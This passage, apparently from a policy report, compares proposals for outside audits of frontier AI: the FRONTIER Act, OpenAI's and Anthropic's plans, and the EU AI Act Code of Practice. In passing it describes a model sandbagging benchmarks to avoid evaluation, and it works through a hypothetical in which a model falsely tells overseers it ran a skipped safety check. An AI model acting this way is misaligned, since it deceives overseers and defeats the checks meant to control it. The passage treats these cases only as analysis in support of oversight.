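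Khan's critique (2026), which shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. Liability could give the other duties some force, but the blueprint covers it only in a brief statement of principle. Khan also notes that the yearly audit would not check whether a company's public report was complete or its redactions justified. Illinois's written rules do better on this point, though practice may differ.

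There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach, because CAISI is a young institution and an evaluator that can block releases could do a lot of damage by being slow or wrong. But the proposal gives the company the last word when its own judgement is in dispute.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill divides audits into two levels. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

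The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd standard to give a safety evaluator. METR, for example, can estimate whether a model could evade its developer's control, but it has no special ability to estimate how much the model might contribute to medicine. A generous enough estimate of the benefits could also justify almost any risk.

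After a bad finding, the verifier would send its report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the company would have to include this opinion in its own report to the department. Government officials could also ask for a review of redactions they think are too broad.

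The bill would fine companies up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report. It contains no clear penalty for answering the report and then not making the corrections. The department's regulations might fill this gap, because the bill tells officials to specify when corrective action is mandatory. Until they do, a company could publicly disagree with its verifier and continue without making the corrections.

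The strongest consequence applies only in an emergency. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The company could demand a hearing and later go to court. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

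This is the clearest link in any of the proposals between an auditor's finding and halting a model, but the threshold is high. A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be present or impending. If a verifier found that a company's monitoring was poor but couldn't show such a risk, the finding couldn't lead to an emergency order.

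The bill would also limit what the government can do without an auditor. In June, after the government clashed with Anthropic over its Fable and Mythos models, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government had both the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, could stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. Companies would be better protected from arbitrary orders, and the public would depend more on the Secretary's judgement.

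Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praises the combination of competing verifiers and revocable licences. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. That may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a nonprofit, but it leaves the government as the only body that can punish a careless verifier.

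Critics have concentrated on the loss of state powers. ArcaMax reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the June draft turned the current floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Khan objected that OpenAI's blueprint could let Congress override state laws before a federal system was ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, the gap between state and federal rules would probably be short for yearly audits. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, companies would need a federal audit by early 2028, about when the Illinois duty begins. Licensed verifiers would take longer, because the department would first have to write rules and approve a verifier. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

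### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei would give the government a broader power to intervene. In a June essay, he argued that the transparency laws of 2025 were no longer enough, citing the discovery that Mythos Preview posed serious cybersecurity risks. He called for mandatory outside testing and for letting the government block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. In an accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also proposed that at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

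The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the proposed power over releases to cover risky training too. It also called for evaluators inside the companies and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Under this plan, private evaluators would supply evidence and the government would decide what to do about it. This division is sensible because METR's staff can judge whether a test was sound, but nobody elected them to decide whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may train its next model. The government's power over training would also apply earlier than OpenAI's pre-release check. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, warned in June that tying tests to a release would create pressure to finish them quickly. She preferred to assess each company's most capable models regularly,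 perhaps every quarter.

The plan depends heavily on the officials who hold the power. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk in more detail by requiring written reasons, hearings and expiry dates.

### Regulatory capture and smaller companies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The fear here is that Anthropic could afford audits and tests that would keep new competitors out. Khan has a milder concern about OpenAI's blueprint, that audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" for startups as they reach the frontier.

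The cost of the audit itself is a weak basis for this fear. Brundage and colleagues put the price of their second assurance level at $1 million or more. For the smallest company that Illinois covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. A company that only just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and three such audits would add 0.3% to that. Staff time would cost more, and a startup has fewer lawyers to spare, but these are not small businesses in the ordinary sense. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the bill by saying that it targets only a handful of companies (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

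Delay could be a bigger burden. A startup with one model and a few months of money left would suffer more from a 90-day wait than Google would. But Amodei's wait would apply when a much stronger model is about to help build its successor, so it would mostly hold back the leading companies, which in late 2026 include Anthropic.

Sacks's charge is more convincing when applied to who writes the standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on its methods for measuring self-improving AI, because the developers have the models and much of the expertise. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring public consultation on each change and by paying for experts who don't work for the companies. Dropping the audits would leave the companies to set their own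 standards and judge whether they meet them.

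## External evaluation under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, independent experts wrote the detailed standards for frontier AI, and companies and campaigners argued with them over each draft. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a model, fine its developer and have the model withdrawn. But the request that developers bring in outside evaluators appears only in a voluntary code of practice.

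### What the Act itself requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, which is a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

Article 55 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page) requires companies to "perform model evaluation" with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article makes the company responsible for the tests but doesn't specify who runs them, so a company could use only its own staff. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions both internal and independent external testing,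 as appropriate. Much of the later argument was about who decides what is appropriate.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most providers of these systems assess themselves. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they follow official European standards, but otherwise they need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. AI in products such as medical devices also needs this approval where product law already requires an outside check.

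A notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing to certify it, but no outside evaluator of a frontier model can do the same. A hospital's diagnostic software may therefore need outside approval even though the general-purpose model inside it does not.

Companies don't have to follow the high-risk rules yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, had postponed some of them to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. But enforcement against general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

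### Four versions of one clause

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to write the Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chaired one of the working groups. The experts received 427 submissions before they started, 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it may also do so in other ways.

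| Version | Outside check before release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | None listed |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | Risks that the company can show are no greater than those of models already on the market, if it has the expertise to assess them itself; no assessor found |
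| Third draft, March 2025 | Assessments by "independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified" | Models derived from a safe model or as safe as an earlier one; no assessor found; nothing due before November 2025 |
| Final text, July 2025 | "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Models as safe as an earlier one; no evaluator found |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November. The draft was broad but vague. It suggested that the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" do the testing. The drafters asked readers what would make an evaluator appropriate, and how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

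Companies replied that a strict rule could become "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other groups insisted on mandatory testing before release. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out a compromise. A company could go without an outside assessor for a given risk if it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model didn't add to existing dangers. It would hand over the assessment results only when it released the model, and it could disagree with the assessor's recommendations. This addressed the companies' concern about pre-approval, but it also meant that an assessor's warning could not delay a release.

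The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) extended the requirement for outside assessment to all the systemic risks a company had identified, however expert the company's own staff were. In return, it gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors and let them turn down any who wouldn't protect their commercial secrets, even if that left them without an assessor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the drafters had "considerably diluted" the Code's safeguards since the first draft, but it welcomed making it harder for companies to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

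The final text dropped the grace period and an option for the AI Office to recognise particular assessors. It also requires outsiders only to evaluate the model, whereas the third draft would have had them assess systemic risks, with model evaluations as one part of that work. An evaluator might find that a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, but wouldn't have to judge whether the company's safeguards and security bring the overall risk down to an acceptable level.

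Companies also avoided an outside check on whether they keep their own promises. The second draft called for a review six months after each release. A company's own staff could do it, but the draft listed a positive result from an external auditor as one possible measure of success. Companies complained about paperwork, and the third draft dropped the review. The final text restored a check at least once a year, which the company can do itself. Illinois will require an outside auditor to do much the same check.

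### What companies and critics wanted

The fullest statement of the companies' case is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register. It argues that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, so a code meant to help them comply shouldn't take that choice away. It adds that few people are qualified to assess systemic risks from models, that the science is young, and that compulsory assessments would use scarce resources without a clear benefit.

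The legal argument has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that objects to one clause can try to comply with the Act another way. This may be harder than it sounds, because the company would have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach was good enough.

The submission's alternative would have greatly weakened the clause. The Code would have encouraged external assessment, but not required it, and only when three conditions all held: the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. A leading developer with a large safety team would almost never meet the second condition. But lack of expertise is only one reason to bring in an outsider. Another is that even the best in-house experts have an interest in seeing the model released.

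Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported broader objections from twelve trade associations, which called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and considered its reporting duties too cumbersome.

On the other side, the think tank interface (2025) argued that strict third-party assessments would protect citizens and help European business. A European company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect that model, so it has a commercial reason to want an independent opinion. The only aim listed in the German register for the Future of Life Institute's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) is that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The economist Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy warned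 that large American companies were influencing the Code and that it might merely legitimise what they already did. Küsters's *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* identifies the role of external evaluations as one of the questions that remain unclear.

External evaluation is now the default, and a company has to justify leaving it out. This gives the critics most of what they wanted on whether outsiders take part, though the companies did better on what the outsiders do.

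### Who counts as independent

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The company must also not control the evaluator's conclusions, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help to ensure this. This definition is clearer than the White House accord's and close to the one Anthropic gave in October 2026.

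A company may pay its evaluator, as long as the evaluator does not depend on the company. A consultancy with thousands of clients could probably accept a fee from OpenAI and still qualify, but a nonprofit that got most of its income from OpenAI probably could not. Cases in between, such as the work of Accenture's Faculty unit at Anthropic, are harder to judge because the Code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one company.

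The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security, but nobody accredits them. A company could pick the most lenient of several qualified candidates, as in Gujarat before the trial, although here the AI Office will read its reasons.

### What the evaluator sees

Evaluators should get "adequate" access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and enough computing power. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that interpreted these terms generously would give evaluators far more than black-box access, but one that read "as appropriate" narrowly could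 give them much less and still argue that it had complied.

The Code also bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

But the Code gives evaluators access only to a model and information about it. It doesn't entitle them to interview staff, read internal messages or examine how the company decides on releases. A company must complete the full assessment, including the outside evaluation, before it puts a model on the market, but during development it can rely on lighter tests that don't have to involve outsiders. So Apollo Research's complaint about late testing applies to the Code too.

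After a model is released, the Code asks companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures. It also contains much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Companies promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find.

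### When a company can do without one

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company has to expect that the new model could not cause harm in a materially different way, find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. It can ignore small gains in capability that don't add materially to the risk. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a company might need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

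This exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is less convincing when the safe example is a model released before the Code appeared in July 2025. Such a model can qualify even if no outsider ever evaluated it, as long as the company has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This matters less each month, since new frontier models are well beyond those of mid-2025. A more lasting weakness is that the company runs the benchmarks itself, and they can be "light-weight". A model that deliberately underperformed on them could look no more dangerous than its predecessor and escape the outside evaluation most likely to detect the underperformance.

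The second exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may then release the model. In the spring of 2025, when companies were pointing to the shortage of evaluators, this exemption might have applied so often that the requirement had little effect. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found several evaluators, so another leading company would have trouble claiming that none existed.

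### What gets published

The AI Office sees much more than the public. Each company sends it a report on the model by the time of release, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days for the full version. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations, describes the access outsiders had, and explains whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, whereas in Illinois the attorney general may have to work from a redacted audit.

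Evaluators' own reports also go to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A restrictive agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's wording from the office, though the company would still have to report the test results. The office could overcome this restriction by demanding further documents.

The public may get very little information, because companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Evaluators who test a model after release have a stronger right to publish. The company can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. This limit of about six weeks falls between the 60 days suggested in the second draft and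 the maximum of 30 days in the third.

### What the AI Office can do

Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself. An outside evaluator who disagrees can't stop the company, though the AI Office may be able to.

The office can demand information from a company and, if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The company wouldn't choose these experts and couldn't dismiss them.

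Article 92 is designed for occasional investigations. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow up something odd on the day they notice it, while the office must first consult a board of national representatives and, in compliance cases, show that it tried asking for information. The office has stronger rights than METR but will therefore probably learn about most problems later.

If the office finds a serious problem, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. Under Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation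 in Illinois. Companies can also be liable for incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

However, the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. A company that signed the Code and then skipped the external evaluation would have broken a voluntary promise. That would make the office suspicious and deprive the company of its easiest defence, but the office would still need to show that the company's own testing fell short of Article 55 or that the company had failed in some other legal duty.

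### Who signed, and what has happened since August

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the clauses on external evaluation. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk.

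Fourteen months later, Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which includes an external auditor. Meta objected to the whole Code, so its refusal to sign doesn't prove it opposed outside evaluators. But it accepted an outside check in an agreement without penalties and declined an outside check that a regulator would use to judge its compliance.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. These requests are the office's mildest tool, and it needs the answers before it can justify using most of the stronger ones.

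The AI Office is limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. They must cover every model with systemic risk on the European market, while METR has committed six people to Anthropic alone. Outside experts could help, but the office would be hiring from the same small field as the companies.

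Critics already think the office is too passive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, had urged the office to use its powers more actively. Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, barring exceptional circumstances. Benifei's complaint suggests that the office was relying on OpenAI to disclose the breach, though it doesn't show that the company missed that deadline.

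The office has since gained other sources of information. The Commission has opened a complaints channel for the public, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for people who work with the companies that develop those models. The confidential channel could help an employee who wants to report a problem but is afraid to be seen talking to an outside evaluator.

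### The audits of online platforms

The EU already requires audits in a related field. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent firm each year to check whether they meet their duties, such as assessing the risks their services pose to society and explaining how they moderate content. The auditor has access to all relevant data and premises and can question the company.

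The independence rules are more specific than those in the AI Code. An audit firm can't sell the platform other services related to what it audits in the year before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result, though the platform still chooses and pays the firm.

Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to describe how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information if it gives regulators the full version. By contrast, a frontier AI company that follows the Code doesn't have to publish an outside opinion on whether it complies.

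Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, with large accounting firms doing much of the auditing. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion even though auditors found that they met most of their duties, because the audit rules require a negative opinion if any single conclusion is negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to which platform is safest. The separate conclusions on each duty are more informative, and an AI audit that gives an overall pass or fail would need them too.

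The platform auditors also lacked standards. The Digital Services Act contains many words such as "reasonable" and "effective", and auditors often relied on benchmarks the platform had supplied. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating. That was understandable for a firm that didn't want to contradict a regulator, but it left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

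So far, the regulator's own investigations have mattered more for penalties than the audits have. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, almost a year before X published its first audit.

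## Whether support for different audits can be added together

The White House accord, OpenAI's pilots and the EU Code all call for some kind of outside check, and 98% of the experts surveyed in 2023 wanted outside audits. These endorsements can't be added up to show that audits are a safe bet, because far fewer people may support any particular audit design than support audits in general. A company has to decide what its auditor sees, who pays, which standard applies, what the auditor may publish and what follows from a bad finding.

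### The arithmetic of joint support

Suppose 100 experts judge a proposed audit that gives a specific answer to each of those five questions, and each answer has 80 supporters. If the same 80 people support every answer, 80% support the whole design. But the 20 who reject the access terms could all be different people from the 20 who reject the payment terms, and likewise for the other three answers. Then every expert would reject one answer, and nobody would support the whole design.

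The share of people who support every choice is at least 100% minus the sum of the shares who don't support each one. If the shares of supporters are p₁ to pₙ, this minimum is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative. The share who support every choice can't exceed support for the least popular one.

| Support for each of five choices | Lowest possible joint support | If views on each choice are unrelated | Highest possible joint support |
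|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% | 98% |

If each choice had 98% support, at most 10% of people could reject at least one, so it would hardly matter who they were. At 80% support, it matters a great deal whether the same people object to each choice. The objections probably overlap, since someone who wants auditors to see more may also want them to publish more. But a security specialist might let auditors read everything on condition that they publish very little.

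In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents supported model audits before deployment, 43 supported access for independent researchers, 34 supported publishing results and 32 supported governance audits. The numbers who did not express support were 1, 8, 17 and 19, which add up to 45. Even if these were all different people, at least 6 respondents supported all four statements, and at most 32 did. Many of those who did not express support had skipped the statements on publication and governance, which were optional. If everyone who skipped the one on publication also skipped the one on governance, the minimum rises to 19. If only strong agreement counts as support, the range is 0 to 17. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the exact numbers.

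Even an exact count would leave out most of the differences between audits, because the survey had no questions about payment, standards or consequences. The 98% figure measures support for commissioning an audit, so it can't go in the bottom row of the table as if it applied to each of those choices.

People can also accept an audit design without liking every part of it. An expert who dislikes company-paid auditors might still prefer one to no auditor, so finding no support for any part of a design wouldn't prove that everyone opposed the whole. Others may reject a design whose parts they would accept separately. Someone might accept redactions if the auditor were financially independent, and a company-paid auditor if the full report were public, but object to a company that both pays the auditor and edits the report. To measure support for a design, researchers would have to ask about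 the design as a whole.

### One finding under five schemes

Suppose an auditor tests a model three weeks before its planned release. In 12 of 200 tests, the model tells its overseers that it ran a safety check it had skipped. The company replies that the tests were artificial and that the model wouldn't do this in ordinary use. The table compares what could happen next. Its high-level audit is AAL-3, the high-assurance level that auditors could not yet deliver when Brundage and colleagues proposed the scale in January 2026.

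| Scheme | Who learns of the deception | Who can remove it from the report | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, minimum terms | The company and its board committee | The accord sets no rule, so the contract decides | The committee ensures that the company deals with the problem, but there is no penalty if it fails |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI; if Transluce finds it, also the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but not the public while the model is internal-only | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, though in Apollo's case not because a finding is unfavourable | The announced terms require no particular action |
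| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public to the extent that METR can report it | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did | The announced terms require no particular action |
| EU Code of Practice | The company and the AI Office; the public may get a summary | The company can remove commercial secrets from the summary, but only what national security law requires from the AI Office's copy | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by its own criteria and reports its reasoning |
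| AAL-3 audit | Executives, the board and sometimes regulators get the full report; others may get a summary or redacted version | The company can correct factual errors and protect secrets, but must not unduly influence the conclusions | The auditor reflects the finding in its conclusions; whether the release stops depends on the company or the law |

None of the five schemes gives the auditor the power to stop the release. In Europe, the AI Office could investigate, and the Commission could eventually have the model withdrawn. OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, so an auditor's finding could lead to a delay if it reached the committee and the committee decided to act.

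Under the accord, an audit's effect depends largely on what counts as dealing with the problem. The company could find out why the model lied and change its training. It could also train the model on the 200 tests until it passed them, then tell the board committee that the failure rate had fallen from 6% to zero. The number would be correct, but the model might still lie in situations that the tests didn't cover. The government might not hear about either response. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but the accord's four layers don't include sending that board the auditors' reports.

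METR's arrangement looks much better for the public, since *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic couldn't silence METR's staff. But Anthropic could remove the details of the 12 lies, because a test result on an unreleased model is non-public information. METR might then publish a general warning without being able to show readers what the model did.

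Someone who supports audits so that the board knows about dangers could be satisfied with the accord. Someone who wants a regulator to know would prefer the EU Code, and someone who wants the public to know would prefer METR's terms. All three could have answered "strongly agree" in 2023.

### Audit washing and false reassurance

A weak audit could leave people worse off than no audit if it persuaded them to trust something they would otherwise have questioned. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu (2022) use "audit washing" to describe how an inadequate audit can give a company credit while its harmful practices continue. The term follows "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. Goodman and Trehu argue that an audit needs to make clear who conducts it, what they examine, why, and by what standard.

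In January 2021, the hiring software company HireVue publicised an outside audit of its candidate assessments as evidence that they were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the audit, objected that it covered a narrow use of the software and didn't examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. An employer who read only the publicity could have concluded that an auditor had cleared the whole product.

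The French company Poly Implant Prothèse shows how much harm misplaced trust in a certificate can do. It filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body responsible for the company, had certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland reviewed documents and procedures but did not test the silicone, and it announced its inspections in advance, so the company hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. An auditor hired under the White House accord could make a similar mistake by confirming that a company has controls without testing what its model does.

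Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, described the general pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). As audits spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations learned to keep records that auditors could easily check. The audits reassured outsiders even when it was unclear whether the work had improved, and after a failure people tended to demand more auditing. Power relies more on interpreting institutions and cases than on measurement, so the book is better evidence of how false reassurance arises than of how common it is.

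OpenAI's pilot with Apollo is a current test case. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say that six outside experts had spent four months inside the company and had not found that its models subvert their controls. Many people would take that as good news, even if the experts could not look in the right places.

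The pilot has some protection against this. Apollo plans two public reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess, and it can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, as Mowshowitz reports. Readers of the full reports shouldn't be misled, although readers of OpenAI's summary might be. The cases from other fields are strong evidence that audits can falsely reassure people. For frontier AI, the evidence so far shows only that the conditions for false reassurance exist. Nobody has documented a customer or official taking a larger risk because of a frontier AI audit.

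### Whether audits displace laws

Companies could also use voluntary audits to head off stricter laws. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, 2019). Voters, activists and government officials were told about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and asked what they wanted the government to do. Even fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is relevant when the White House presents six leading AI companies together.

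These were survey experiments about the environment, so they don't show that a legislature dropped a particular bill. The timing also makes it hard to blame the autumn's audits for weakening state AI laws. Legislators in California and New York had deleted their audit clauses, and Illinois had enacted its law, before the accord or the embedded pilots existed, so any effect of the accord on legislation can only appear later.

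The early evidence is mixed. Gyges already sees METR's place at Anthropic as a way to avoid real oversight. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, and Amodei followed a voluntary pledge with a call for legislation. When Transluce announced its OpenAI pilot, it warned that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". Displacement is a serious possibility, and there is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is too early to say that it has happened here.

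### Costs and leaks

Audits could become a barrier to smaller companies even if the largest can easily afford them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less typically paid $1.14 for financial audits for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion. Requiring the same AI audit of every company could have a similar effect.

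The laws and bills on frontier AI mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. It is more likely to arise through customers and insurers. If a hospital or bank started demanding an expensive certificate from every supplier of AI software, a startup might lose the contract even if no law required an audit. For frontier developers themselves, cost is the weakest of the four objections to a weak audit, although a cheap audit that finds nothing would still waste money.

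Security is a more immediate problem. An auditor's laptop or email account gives attackers another possible way in, and METR's two incidents in 2026 show that attackers do try. METR limits the damage by sorting confidential information into six levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An auditor with fewer staff or less experience might protect secrets less well.

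However, auditors probably account for a small share of the security risk, and evidence of serious harm from an AI auditor's leak is still lacking. In December, EconoTimes reported in a headline, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to nation-state hackers. A thief might find it easier to attack a company with thousands of employees than the six METR staff who work on its machines. The risk justifies handling auditors' access carefully, but it also gives companies a reason to want auditors who can test their security.

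### Agreement without a shared reason

People can agree on something useful without sharing a theory, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that societies often work this way. Some people want to protect endangered species because animals matter for their own sake, some because the species may be useful to humans, and others for religious reasons. They can all support the same protection without settling which reason is right. Requiring them to agree on the reason first could leave the species unprotected.

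Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They wanted researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers to cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different views. An outside audit is a natural candidate because giving an auditor access to a company's test logs can benefit people with different concerns. A civil rights lawyer might want the auditor to read the logs because they could reveal discrimination, an insurer because they would help to price coverage, and someone worried about losing control of AI because they could reveal deception.

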